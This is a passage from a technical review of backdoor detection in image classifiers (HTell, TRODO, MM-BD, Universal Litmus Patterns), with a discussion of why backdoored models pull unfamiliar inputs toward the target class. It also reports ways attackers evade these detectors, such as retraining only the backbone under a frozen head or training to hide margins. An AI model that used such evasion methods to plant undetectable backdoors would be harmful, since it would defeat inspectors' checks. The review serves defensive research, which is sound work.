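HTell also worked well against newer attacks designed to hide the backdoor's traces. It identified the right target in 87 of 88 models with such backdoors and wrongly flagged 3 of 88 clean ones. Detection was somewhat harder when fewer training images were poisoned. Among CIFAR-10 ResNets, HTell detected all 48 models with 10% poisoned training images and 43 of 48 with 1%. All-to-all backdoors often produce no single peak, so for those the team compared the whole pattern of responses with that of clean models.

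The pull need not be close to 100%. For one set of ten-class house-number classifiers, HTell's threshold was an average probability of 17.9%, compared with 10% for an even split. HTell caught all 60 backdoored models in that set and flagged none of the 30 clean ones. Yu and colleagues also tried plain counts of the winning class, which are the closest equivalent to an OOD share. Counts detected 96.5% of backdoored models with 4.9% false alarms, a fairly small drop in performance from average probabilities. They did worst on CIFAR-10, where they detected 89.3%.

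The most effective kind of noise depends on the backbone. For ResNet-18, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 detected 99.1% of backdoored models, while normally distributed numbers detected 81.3%. For EfficientNet, the rates were 62.5% and 96.8%. The results differ because some backbones produce only positive features and others produce both signs, and the random numbers work best when they cover the range that the head normally receives. A tester who used one kind of noise for every model would therefore miss many backdoors. Similarly, a single $\sigma$ might not have suited all of Erichson and colleagues' networks.

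Together, these results are good evidence that trigger backdoors usually leave the head with a bias toward the target class. In *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) found matching traces in the weights, since the target class often has unusually large weights or an unusually large bias in the last layer. It is less clear how this bias affects the classification of a photograph of a cow, because the backbone might turn cows into features that the head assigns firmly to some other class, and HTell never runs a photograph through the backbone. HTell's test models also had no semantic backdoors, so its results can't be compared directly with the counts on photographs.

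An attacker can also remove the bias from the head while keeping the backdoor. Yu, Yin and colleagues trained clean models, froze their heads, and then retrained only the backbones on poisoned data. The triggers still worked, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. HTell's detection rate dropped to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on road signs. When the team fed the noise in one block earlier, the detection rate rose to 92.1% and 89.3%, so the bias had mostly moved into the last part of the backbone.

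## Tests with optimised inputs and with triggers on unfamiliar images

Tests with random noise can easily miss a backdoor that affects only a small region of the space of possible images. An inspector who has the model's weights can search for that region by changing an unfamiliar image step by step to make the model more confident. Detectors that work this way distinguish backdoored models from clean ones fairly well in their developers' own tests. But these tests mostly show that a backdoor makes it easier to alter unfamiliar images so that the model assigns them to a class, which does not mean that the model would have assigned the unaltered images to the target class.

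### Known triggers on noise and outliers

An inspector who already knew the trigger would not need to search. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, added triggers from several attacks to OOD images, including Gaussian noise, and measured the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Backdoored models were clearly more confident than a clean classifier on the triggered images, across very different kinds of trigger.

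So a trigger seems to work even when the subject underneath is unfamiliar. This fits the road-sign network of Gu and colleagues, in which some neurons seemed to respond to the trigger alone. However, comparing a backdoored model with a clean one can't show how much of the confidence comes from the trigger, because backdoored models can be very confident even about noise with no trigger, as Erichson and colleagues found. Measuring the trigger's contribution requires testing the same backdoored model with and without it.

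Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024), in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods*, made this comparison while studying how backdoors affect outlier detection, essentially OOD detection under another name. They trained models with nine existing attacks and with a new one, BATOD, and used MSP to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Familiar images | Nine existing attacks, no trigger | Nine existing attacks, with triggers | BATOD, no trigger | BATOD, with triggers |
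|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.7 to 90.1 | 46.8 to 68.4 | 90.3 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.7 to 90.0 | 36.8 to 67.4 | 90.5 | 9.3 |
| Street scenes | 79.5 to 82.9 | 44.2 to 60.1 | 84.1 | 2.3 |
| Faces | 94.3 to 96.8 | 40.6 to 81.8 | 97.9 | 2.7 |
| Brain scans | 91.6 to 94.9 | 39.1 to 55.8 | 95.3 | 1.9 |

Without triggers, the backdoored models could still distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With triggers, the existing attacks mostly reduced the AUROC to around chance. Both kinds of image probably carried the trigger. If so, the likely reason is that a triggered cat and a triggered flower both get the target label with nearly full confidence, so confidence no longer separates them. Taghavi and Mirzaei conclude that existing attacks have little effect on outlier detection, but this fits their results without triggers much better than their results with them.

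BATOD uses some triggers that make unfamiliar images look familiar and others that make familiar images look unfamiliar. When both are used, the model is nearly always more confident about the unfamiliar image than the familiar one. It is unclear how much each kind contributes, because the paper's tables give different results. With only the first kind, the AUROC on street scenes is 19.8% in one table and 2.5% or 3.6% in another.

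Only the results without triggers apply to ordinary OOD inputs, and they include no clean model as a baseline. On CIFAR-10, these AUROCs ranged from 79.7% to 90.1%, depending on the attack. If a clean model trained the same way scored 95%, backdoors would seem to make unfamiliar images look more familiar, but if it scored 85%, they would seem to make little difference on average.

### How TRODO works

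An inspector usually doesn't know the trigger. TRODO, the detector that Mirzaei and colleagues built, therefore looks for a small change to the image that has a similar effect. They call the regions where a backdoored model mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones "blind spots", and they expect a small push to move an OOD image into one. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a small set of clean training images and apply three harsh transformations to each in random order, such as stretching it, rotating it, or cutting out a piece and pasting it elsewhere. The results look somewhat like training images but no longer belong to any class, so they serve as near-OOD inputs.
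2. Run each image $x$ through the suspect model and record its MSP, $s(x)$.
3. Change the image to raise its MSP, while staying within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of the original.
4. Average the rise over all the images.
5. Flag the model if the average exceeds a threshold.

The third step uses projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking classifiers (here it climbs, despite its name):

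$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x s(x^t)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows whether each colour value should go up or down to make the model more confident, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. If the new image is further than $\epsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the nearest allowed point. TRODO takes ten steps. With $x_i^*$ for the final version of image $x_i$, the average rise over $n$ images is

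$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i^*) - s(x_i)\right]$$

Mirzaei and colleagues call $S$ the signature. Its usefulness depends on the choice of $\epsilon$, since a large enough change would make any model confident. To choose $\epsilon$, they train a clean classifier of the same architecture, called a surrogate, and find the smallest change that raises its average MSP on the OOD images to 50%. For ResNet-18 this distance is about 0.048. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by less than 0.001 on average.

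The surrogate also provides the threshold. Mirzaei and colleagues calculate the rise for individual images, convert each to $-\log(1 - S_i)$, and fit a normal distribution to the results. They then set the threshold so that the largest of 50 such values would stay below it 95% of the time. For ResNet-18 the threshold is about 1.15 on this scale, which corresponds to a rise of 0.68. (Their pseudocode compares 1.15 with $S$ itself, which must be a slip, because $S$ can't exceed 1 and the detector would never flag anything.)

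In this invented example, an inspector tests two ten-class models on the same four OOD images:

| | Clean model, MSP before and after | Rise | Backdoored model, MSP before and after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.15, 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Image 2 | 0.25, 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15, 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Image 3 | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25, 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Image 4 | 0.30, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20, 0.92 | 0.72 |
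| Average | | 0.40 | | 0.73 |

The clean model's signature of 0.40 is below the threshold of 0.68 and the backdoored model's 0.73 is above it, so TRODO classifies both correctly. Before the push, both models had an average MSP of 0.20, so a test based on confidence alone would not have separated them.

TRODO-Zero is a version for inspectors who have no clean training images. It uses about a thousand photographs from Tiny ImageNet instead, and applies the same transformations to them because some classifiers would recognise some of the subjects.

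### Accuracy on known and adaptive attacks

Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five datasets, with all-to-one and all-to-all backdoors. For each combination they had 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones, 20 for each of eight attacks, so guessing would be right half the time. The main results are for ResNet-18:

| Training images | All-to-one, TRODO | All-to-one, TRODO-Zero | All-to-all, TRODO | All-to-all, TRODO-Zero |
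|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91.2% | 80.9% | 90.0% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 82.7% | 89.3% | 80.4% |
| GTSRB road signs | 96.6% | 84.8% | 92.6% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 75.5% | 82.4% | 74.8% |
| PubFig faces | 88.1% | 73.2% | 83.2% | 75.0% |
| Average | 90.7% | 79.4% | 87.5% | 79.2% |

An accuracy of 90.7% means about 30 mistakes among 320 models. The averages don't show how many of these were false alarms and how many were missed backdoors. If all were false alarms, TRODO would have wrongly flagged 19% of the clean models.

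Adversarial training, which defeats some other detectors, reduced TRODO's average accuracy on all-to-one backdoors only slightly, from 90.7% to 87.3%. The proportion of poisoned training images also made little difference, and average accuracy was 88.8% when the attacker poisoned 1% of them. The type of attack mattered more. Among the MNIST models, accuracy was 100% for an attack that blends a faint picture into the image and 68.1% for SSBA's image-specific triggers.

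The results were worse on TrojAI, a public series of test sets from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. TRODO's accuracy was between 77.2% and 86.2% in rounds 0 to 4, and 61.3% in round 11. Almost half the models in each set have backdoors, so 61.3% is not much better than guessing. The models and attacks become more complex from round to round, and the later rounds are probably closer to what an inspector would face outside a laboratory.

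TRODO is also rather sensitive to its settings. On CIFAR-10, raising the mark that determines $\epsilon$ from 50% to 60% reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 81.0%, while 70% gave 87.5%. Because accuracy changes so erratically, it is a little suspicious that 50% was the best setting for four of the five datasets. Each new architecture needs its own surrogate, distance and threshold. But Mirzaei and colleagues list only one threshold for each architecture and source of OOD images, so the same cutoff apparently applies to a ten-class digit classifier and a hundred-class photograph classifier.

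Attackers who know about TRODO can make it less accurate. Mirzaei and colleagues, who built the detector, trained backdoored models in two ways designed to evade it. TRODO's average accuracy fell to 85.3% and 87.1% on all-to-one backdoors, and to 82.7% and 75.9% on all-to-all backdoors. These losses are moderate, but a determined attacker might find better evasions than the detector's own developers did.

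### Near and far sources of OOD images

Near-OOD images should suit TRODO better than far-OOD ones, because they lie closer to the boundaries of the model's classes and need less of a push. To test this, Mirzaei and colleagues tried four sources of OOD images. They measured each source's distance from the training images with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from two sets of images. In this selection of the results, the distance is in brackets:

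| Source of OOD images | MNIST models | CIFAR-10 models | CIFAR-100 models | PubFig models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.6% (67) | 78.7% (145) | 69.5% (138) | 72.1% (120) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.3% (118) | 82.6% (92) | 74.3% (124) | 73.2% (137) |
| Animals and vehicles (STL-10) | 70.9% (134) | 96.8% (76) | 82.0% (91) | 85.4% (89) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.2% (108) | 91.0% (72) | 86.7% (79) | 88.1% (96) |

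Closer sources generally gave higher accuracy. Clothing was the best source for digit models and the worst for the other three groups. For CIFAR-10, however, accuracy was 5.8 points lower with Tiny ImageNet than with STL-10, even though Tiny ImageNet is slightly closer. STL-10 covers nearly the same ten categories as CIFAR-10, so after the harsh transformations its images may be near-OOD in a way the distance measure doesn't capture. For the face models, clothing also did slightly worse than house numbers despite being closer.

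The Tiny ImageNet results exactly match TRODO's results with clean training data, yet TRODO-Zero, which uses Tiny ImageNet as its source, scored 80.9% instead of 91.2% on MNIST. It is therefore unclear whether the pushed images here came from Tiny ImageNet or whether that dataset was used only to set the distance and threshold.

### Where the unaltered images start

Mirzaei and colleagues assume that a model spreads its probability almost evenly across the classes for an OOD image, so that the MSP is about $1/k$ for $k$ classes, or 10% for a ten-class model. Hendrycks and Gimpel's clean classifiers were often far more confident. Their digit classifier had an average MSP of 91% on Gaussian noise. If an image starts at that level, its MSP can rise by only 9 percentage points, however many blind spots the model has.

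If TRODO used strong noise, it could even classify backdoored models as clean and clean ones as backdoored. Erichson and colleagues' backdoored ResNets were already so confident about noise that their average MSP couldn't rise by more than about 0.1, so TRODO would classify them as clean. TRODO uses transformed pictures instead, and the MSP on these may well start much lower. Still, an inspector who gets a small signature should check the starting MSP before concluding that the model is clean.

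A large signature doesn't show that a model assigns unaltered OOD images to the target class. TRODO relies only on MSP, so the backdoored model in the invented example might give the four images four different labels, both before and after the push. TRODO also works nearly as well on all-to-all backdoors, where every class is a target, so it can't depend on a pull toward one class. An experimenter could look for such a pull by counting the predicted classes before and after the push in both clean and backdoored models.

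### The largest margin for each class

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, do compare classes. For each class $c$, their detector searches for the image on which that class's logit leads the next-highest logit by the most:

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ z_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} z_k(x) \right]$$

The search starts from 30 images of random pixels and changes each one to increase the lead. Wang and colleagues call the largest lead it finds the maximum margin. Each image may change by any amount as long as its pixel values stay in the normal range, so the final image need not look like anything recognisable.

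Wang and colleagues expect the target class of a backdoored model to have a much larger margin than the other classes. MM-BD fits a probability distribution to every class's margin except the largest. It then calculates the probability that the largest of that many margins drawn from the distribution would be at least as large as the one left out. For example, if a ten-class model's largest margin is above 99.9% of the fitted distribution, the probability is $1 - 0.999^9$, or about 0.9%. MM-BD flags a model when the probability is under 5% and identifies the class with the largest margin as the target. The model's other classes serve as the baseline, so the inspector needs no clean images or clean models.

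In their main tests, Wang and colleagues counted a detection only if MM-BD also named the right target. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 76.7% and 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged four of 30 clean ones. They attribute such false alarms to the small number of classes, which leaves only nine margins for estimating the distribution. On CIFAR-100, it detected at least 90% of the backdoored models in each group and flagged none of the 30 clean ones.

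MM-BD detected more backdoored models when the trigger worked on more images. One attack poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so that the labels look correct. When its trigger worked on 11% of images, MM-BD detected one of ten models. At 65% it detected six, at 88% eight, and at 94% all ten.

Class imbalance can also produce a large margin without a backdoor. Clean models trained on far more trucks than anything else produced false alarms when the imbalance was severe. Berta and colleagues' semantic backdoors enlarged the target class, so imbalance could also have affected their results. Class size doesn't fully explain the margins of trigger backdoors, though. Wang and colleagues trained a backdoored model with 4,000 images in every class, and MM-BD still flagged it, with a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

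Someone who controls the training can also make MM-BD give the wrong result. Wang and colleagues trained a clean model to have an abnormally large margin for one class, and MM-BD flagged it although its accuracy was normal. They also trained a backdoored model in a way that hid its margin, and MM-BD did not flag it although its attack success rate was 96%. Training this second model took many hours.

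MM-BD did worse in Mirzaei and colleagues' tests. It averaged 79.3% accuracy on all-to-one backdoors, and 62.1% when the models had adversarial training. It beat TRODO on CIFAR-100, 88.5% to 86.7%. On all-to-all backdoors it averaged 48.7%, no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because no ordinary classes remain to serve as a baseline. When Wang and colleagues used clean models as the baseline, the margins separated target classes from ordinary ones almost perfectly in ten all-to-all models.

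The maximum margin is a better candidate than TRODO's signature for measuring a pull toward the target class, because it is calculated for a particular class. But it describes only the most extreme image the search can find. A classifier could give the frog class by far the largest margin on one strange pattern of pixels and still label hardly any photographs of cows or teapots as frogs.

### Learned test images

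Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, optimised a handful of test images in advance and then showed the same images to every model they inspected. For each of four datasets, they trained about 2,000 networks, half of them with backdoors. They used some of these networks, without changing them, to optimise the images and a simple classifier together until the classifier could identify the backdoored networks from their logits. With ten images and ten classes, the classifier's input is 100 logits per network.

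They then tested the images on other networks, with triggers that had not appeared in the networks used for learning. The AUROC for telling backdoored networks from clean ones was close to 100% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 96% on road signs and 94% on Tiny ImageNet. The method requires training hundreds of models for the same task first, but an inspector can then run the images through a new model in moments.

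These results are closer to the response to ordinary OOD inputs than TRODO's or MM-BD's are, because nobody altered the images to suit the model under inspection. They suggest that backdoors with different triggers change the response to certain fixed, unfamiliar images in similar ways. The change could be a shift toward the target class, but the classifier that detects backdoors uses all the logits, so its success doesn't show which class scores highest. Kolouri and colleagues chose the images because backdoored and clean models respond to them differently, so the difference would presumably be smaller for most photographs.

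Kolouri and colleagues repeated the test with random noise instead of the learned images, using ordinary pixel values and training the same simple classifier on the logits. This worked well on MNIST but was unreliable on road signs and Tiny ImageNet. Even on MNIST, detection accuracy fell to almost 60% when only 1% of the training images were poisoned, while it stayed above 95% with the learned images. This test is far better controlled than Erichson and colleagues' because it used 900 clean MNIST networks, while theirs used five clean models. However, Erichson and colleagues used noise well outside the normal range of pixel values, which may explain their clearer results on photograph classifiers.

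## Explanations for the pull of the target class

Models with semantic backdoors often label unrelated photographs as the target class. Many models with trigger backdoors are extremely confident about strong noise, and in one small demonstration noisy images drifted toward the target class. These results may have different causes. A network might learn to use the target class for anything unfamiliar, or it might fall back on that class because the backdoor made it the largest. Alternatively, the trigger might give the target class an abnormally large lead over the other classes, or the backdoor might make the network more sensitive to small changes of any kind. These explanations lead to different predictions about which inputs the model should assign to the target class and how confident it should be.

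### Learned rejection

Engineers sometimes train a classifier on outliers so that it can recognise unfamiliar images. One way is to add a separate class for them, often called a reject class. Another is outlier exposure, which keeps the original classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the input is an outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) and found that it also helped with kinds of outlier absent from training.

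A semantic backdoor resembles a reject class that shares its label with an ordinary class. When Berta and colleagues added fruit and vegetables to the horse class, the network had to learn a rule that classifies apples as "horse" but not frogs or trucks. That rule could be "round, smooth and brightly coloured" or "unlike the other nine classes". Both fit the training data, but only the second would classify telephones and fish as "horse".

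If the network learned something like the second rule, it should be confident when it labels a telephone "horse", because training pushes the probability of "horse" for an apple toward 100%. The pull should also get stronger when the backdoor images are more varied. The results from outlier exposure make such a general rule plausible, but that method can use a large and varied set of outliers. The attacker here added 2,500 pictures from five categories of fruit and vegetables, which are less likely to teach the network a general rule. One could test this by filling the target class with 2,500 images drawn from all twenty CIFAR-100 superclasses and checking whether the pull on other datasets increases.

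Learned rejection explains patch triggers poorly. In a BadNets-type attack, the poisoned images show horses and frogs with a small square in the corner, and the same animals without the square keep their correct labels. The network therefore can't separate the two groups by whether the subject is unfamiliar. It could still learn a weaker rule, such as "anything odd about the picture means truck", since triggered images do score as slightly unusual on some detectors.

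The input-aware attack, which generates a different trigger for each image, penalizes even the weaker rule during training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the attacker trains the network to keep an image's ordinary label when the image carries another image's trigger, even though it looks odd. MM-BD nevertheless detected eight of ten models with this backdoor, so an abnormally large margin doesn't seem to require the rule. MM-BD's results don't show whether those models also assign unfamiliar photographs to the target class.

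### Class frequency

A network that can't make sense of an image might fall back on how common each class was in training. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found evidence of this. They define the "optimal constant solution" as the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network has to ignore its input:

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

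Here $y_i$ is the label of training image $i$, $N$ is the number of images and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, $f^*$ is the list of class frequencies, so a class that makes up 10% of the training labels gets a probability of 10%.

Kang and colleagues trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs. They measured how unusual a test set was by training a small separate model to distinguish it from the training set. The easier the two sets were to distinguish, the closer the main model's outputs generally came to the optimal constant solution.

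One explanation is that the weights in the later layers respond mainly to a few directions that matter for the training images. The features of an unusual image lie partly outside those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, leaving the effect of the network's biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input is. When researchers set the signal in one of the last layers to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

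The calculation for a semantic backdoor is short. After the attacker adds one CIFAR-100 superclass to a CIFAR-10 class, the frequencies are

$$p_{\text{target}} = \frac{5{,}000 + 2{,}500}{50{,}000 + 2{,}500} = 14.3\%, \qquad p_{\text{other}} = \frac{5{,}000}{52{,}500} = 9.5\%$$

The target class is now 1.5 times as common as any other, which corresponds to a logit lead of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. The effect would be larger for Imagenette, where the attacker adds one ImageNet class. If that class is as big as the others, the target's frequency is 2/11, or 18.2%, compared with 9.1% for each other class.

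A lead of 0.41 could produce almost any OOD share, depending on how much the logits vary from image to image. Suppose that each logit also has a random part, independent of the others and with a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve that makes the calculation easy). The target's share is then:

| Standard deviation of the random part | Target's OOD share |
|---|---|
| 1.28 | 14.3% |
| 0.64 | 20.0% |
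| 0.26 | 45.8% |
| 0.13 | 86.5% |

In the last row, the model assigns most of the images to the target class, but its confidence is under 20% for nearly all of them. So if frequency alone causes a strong pull, confidence should be low.

Class frequency cannot be the main explanation for the results on noise. Erichson and colleagues usually needed to add the trigger to fewer than 5% of the training images. On CIFAR-10, changing 5% of the labels can raise the target's frequency to 15% at most, yet most of their backdoored networks gave most noise images a confidence above 99%. Confidence on noise also jumped in their experiment with trigger intensity, even though the label frequencies stayed the same.

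Class frequency also explains the pull poorly when the attacker poisons very few images. If 1% of CIFAR-10's training images carry the trigger, the target class's frequency rises only to about 10.9%, which would give it a logit lead of less than 0.1 over the other classes. Yu and colleagues' HTell still detected most such models from the bias in the last layer.

Frequency remains a plausible explanation for photographs. The published counts from semantic backdoors come without confidence scores, so a lead of 0.41 might be enough to explain them. Anyone who has the models could easily check this by subtracting 0.41 from the target's logit on every image and counting again. If the target's share fell to the clean level, frequency would probably be the cause. If the share hardly changed, something stronger than frequency would have to be responsible.

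The fallback may not work so neatly in these models, however. Kang and colleagues mostly tested altered versions of familiar things, such as noisy automobiles and sketches of ImageNet objects, rather than photographs of subjects that belong to no class. CIFAR-10's classes are also equally common, so a classifier that falls back on class frequencies gives the same uniform output as one that is unsure. The team's better evidence comes from models trained with other losses, where the best constant output isn't uniform. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has optimised to mislead the model.

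They also prove that, in a simplified two-class network with a single bias in the last layer, training makes the bias proportional to the sum of the labels ($+1$ or $-1$) of the training points with the smallest margin, the ones the network only just gets right. The bias therefore matches the class frequencies only if these points have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. Triggered images are probably easy for the network to classify once it has learned the trigger. If so, few of them would be among the smallest-margin points, and they would affect the bias less than expected from their number.

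The same study weakens the case for learned rejection. In one experiment, the network predicted the reward for choosing each CIFAR-10 class or for abstaining. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned 0. Choosing a class without looking at the image earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ on average, so the best constant policy is to abstain. The network abstained more often as the images became more unusual, although it had never trained on outliers. An output can therefore work like a reject class without such training, so a target class that resembles an "OOD-detector class" is only weak evidence that the network learned to reject.

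### Excess margin

Wang and colleagues argue that the large margins MM-BD finds result from what a trigger has to do. Their clearest argument uses a linear classifier, in which the logit of class $c$ is $g_c(x) = w_c^{\top}x$. They assume that for every training image, including the poisoned ones, the trained classifier gives the labeled class a logit at least $\tau$ higher than that of any other class.

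Take an image $x_s$ from class $s$, say a horse. Without the trigger, "horse" must lead the target class $t$:

$$w_s^{\top}x_s - w_t^{\top}x_s \ge \tau$$

The attacker adds the trigger $v$ to the same image and labels the result $t$, so now the target must lead:

$$w_t^{\top}(x_s + v) - w_s^{\top}(x_s + v) \ge \tau$$

When we add the two inequalities, the terms with $x_s$ cancel:

$$w_t^{\top}v - w_s^{\top}v \ge 2\tau$$

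The trigger has to cancel a lead of at least $\tau$ for "horse" and then create one of at least $\tau$ for the target. With $\tau = 3$, for example, it must shift the difference between the two logits by at least 6. If the attacker poisons images from all the other classes, the same holds for each class, so the trigger by itself gives the target a lead of at least $2\tau$ over each of them.

This argument compares only lower bounds. Ordinary training images guarantee each class a margin of at least $\tau$ on some input, and the trigger guarantees the target class at least $2\tau$. Another class could still have a margin of $5\tau$ on some strange image. The pattern $v$ may also not be a valid image, since an added pattern can have negative values. A detector only needs the target class to stand out, which the bound makes likely but doesn't prove.

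The bound also does little to constrain how the model classifies most OOD inputs, because it restricts the weights only along the direction of the trigger. If an image $u$ has no component in that direction, so $v^{\top}u = 0$, the part of the weights that responds to the trigger adds nothing to any logit. For example, a backdoored model could give an image of a cow in a dark field the same label as a clean model would.

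Excess margin predicts that the pull toward the target class depends on how much an image resembles the trigger. Suppose the trigger turns a black corner white, and the input is noise with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The corner is then half as bright as the trigger on average, so in a linear classifier it adds an average of at least $\tau$ to the target's lead over each class that the attacker poisoned. The other pixels might reinforce or cancel this. Photographs with a white wall or bright sky in that corner should show the same effect, and an experimenter could look for it by sorting OOD photographs by the brightness of the corner.

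For deep networks, which aren't linear, Wang and colleagues rely on an informal argument. A trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image, whereas ordinary images of a class such as birds vary in species, pose and lighting. The network overfits to the repeated trigger, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the others. To illustrate this, they generated 500 two-dimensional points for each of three classes, added either 10 or 100 backdoor points labelled as class 3, and trained a small network each time. Both networks had nearly 91% accuracy and an abnormally large maximum margin for class 3, which was more obvious with 100 backdoor points.

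There is also some causal evidence that large internal activations matter. To repair a backdoored network, the team capped each neuron's activation as low as they could without losing much accuracy on clean images. With 20 clean images per class, this cut the average attack success rate of one set of BadNets backdoors from 99.9% to 1.8%. But the success rate stayed at 99.5% for backdoors triggered by a faint chessboard pattern spread over the whole image. The chessboard hardly raises activations above their normal level, yet MM-BD detects most of these models too, so large margins can arise without unusually large activations.

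Testing the repaired networks on ordinary OOD inputs would help explain the pull. If the limits also returned the target class's share of OOD predictions to normal, the pull would seem to come from the same large activations as the trigger's effect. If the share stayed high, learned rejection or class frequency would be a more likely explanation.

### Sensitivity to small changes

Mirzaei and colleagues support their detector TRODO with two theorems about adversarial risk, which is the average amount by which the best small change to an input can raise some output $h$:

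$$\mathcal{R}_\alpha^{P}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\| \le \alpha} h(x+\delta) - h(x)\right] \approx \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\|\nabla_x h(x)\|$$

The inputs $x$ come from a distribution $P$, and the change $\delta$ has size at most $\alpha$. For very small changes, the risk is $\alpha$ times the average steepness of $h$.

The first theorem describes what happens when the inputs move away from the training distribution. It uses moments, which are averages of products of pixel values. First-order moments are the average values of single pixels, second-order moments are the averages of squares and of products of two pixels, and so on. The theorem takes $P$, adds $s$ to every moment of order $k$ and leaves all other moments alone. For the new distribution $P^k_{+s}$, it gives

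$$\mathcal{R}_\alpha^{P^k_{+s}}(h) \ge \alpha |s| \max_x \left\|\nabla_x \sum_{|\gamma|=k}\frac{\nabla_x^{\gamma} h(x)}{\gamma!}\right\| - \alpha\left\|\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\nabla_x h(x)\right\|$$

The sum runs over the partial derivatives of $h$ of order $k$. The lower bound on the risk increases in proportion to the size of the shift if the derivatives of the next order aren't zero. For small shifts, the second term can exceed the first, which makes the bound negative and uninformative. Real changes, such as rotating a photograph, also alter moments of many orders at once.

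The first theorem doesn't mention backdoors and applies equally to clean models. The second covers training on $n$ clean examples and $m$ poisoned ones, where each poisoned example contains a trigger $t$ and has the target value $y_c$. The clean labels follow an exact linear rule, and training minimises the squared error. The model is either linear or a two-layer network that the proof replaces with a linear approximation around its starting weights, the neural tangent kernel. Mirzaei and colleagues claim that, for the trained weights $\hat w$,

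$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathcal{R}_\alpha^{P}(h, \hat w) = \Omega\left(\frac{m}{n}\|t\|\right)$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times" once the quantity in brackets is large enough. More poisoned examples or a bigger trigger should therefore make the model more sensitive.

This can't be right for very large triggers, as a simple linear case shows. Suppose the input values are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true rule ignores the trigger's direction. With $\rho = m/n$, least squares gives the following weight in that direction:

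$$w = \frac{\rho\, y_c \|t\|}{1 + \rho + \rho\|t\|^2}$$

For $\rho = 0.1$ and $y_c = 1$, the weight is 0.083 when the trigger has size 1, 0.15 at size 3, 0.090 at size 10 and 0.010 at size 100. The weight rises and then falls because a large trigger needs only a small weight to produce the output the attacker wants. The proof seems to go wrong where it multiplies lower bounds on the sizes of a matrix and a vector. A matrix can be large overall and still shrink a particular vector, and this one shrinks vectors along the trigger. The claim that sensitivity increases is still reasonable for small triggers.

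Even if both theorems held as stated, they would not explain the pull toward the target class. The first concerns unfamiliar inputs but involves no backdoor, and the second involves a backdoor but measures risk on familiar inputs. Both are lower bounds, so neither shows that a clean model is less sensitive than a backdoored one. Sensitivity is also not specific to any class, which fits TRODO's success on all-to-all backdoors but not a pull toward one target.

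Erichson and colleagues' analysis of weak noise makes the same point more precisely. Besides the average change in a logit $Z_k$, which is zero, it gives the variance for noise of strength $\sigma$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta Z_k) = \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

This formula agreed well with 1,000 draws of noise on CIFAR-10 networks when $\sigma$ was small. Larger gradients make a logit fluctuate more, but equally in both directions. If the target class starts level with or behind some other class, it can overtake that class at most half the time. Sensitivity alone can therefore lift the target's share above 10%, but not above 50%. If the target class collects nearly all the noise, the cause has to be the network's nonlinear behaviour.

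Part of that behaviour could come from the ReLU function, which many networks use to set negative signals to zero. A filter that detects the trigger and raises the target's logit would get a positive signal from zero-mean noise about half the time. The ReLU would remove the negative signals, so the filter's average output would be about $0.4\sigma$ instead of zero, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the signal before the ReLU. A convolutional network applies the same filter all over the image. Over 64 separate positions, the outputs add up to about $25.5\sigma$ on average, with a standard deviation of only $4.7\sigma$, so the push toward the target would be almost constant.

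A real trigger detector would probably also have a negative bias, so that weak noise wouldn't set it off. This would fit the finding that confidence rises only once the noise is fairly strong. The mechanism would also connect the sink to excess margin, because the filter's effect on the target's logit has to be large enough to override a clearly visible horse. It is a conjecture, but recording which filters respond to noise in a clean and a backdoored network would test it.

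### A control with genuine images

For semantic backdoors, the most useful experiment would separate the effect of the number of images in the target class from that of their content. The simplest version would add 2,500 pictures of horses to the horse class instead of 2,500 pictures of fruit and vegetables. The class would still make up 14.3% of the training set, but the network would not be trained on any outliers.

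CIFAR-10 has no spare horses, but an experimenter can get the same frequencies by using fewer images of everything else. In the following design, each of the other nine classes has about 3,333 images:

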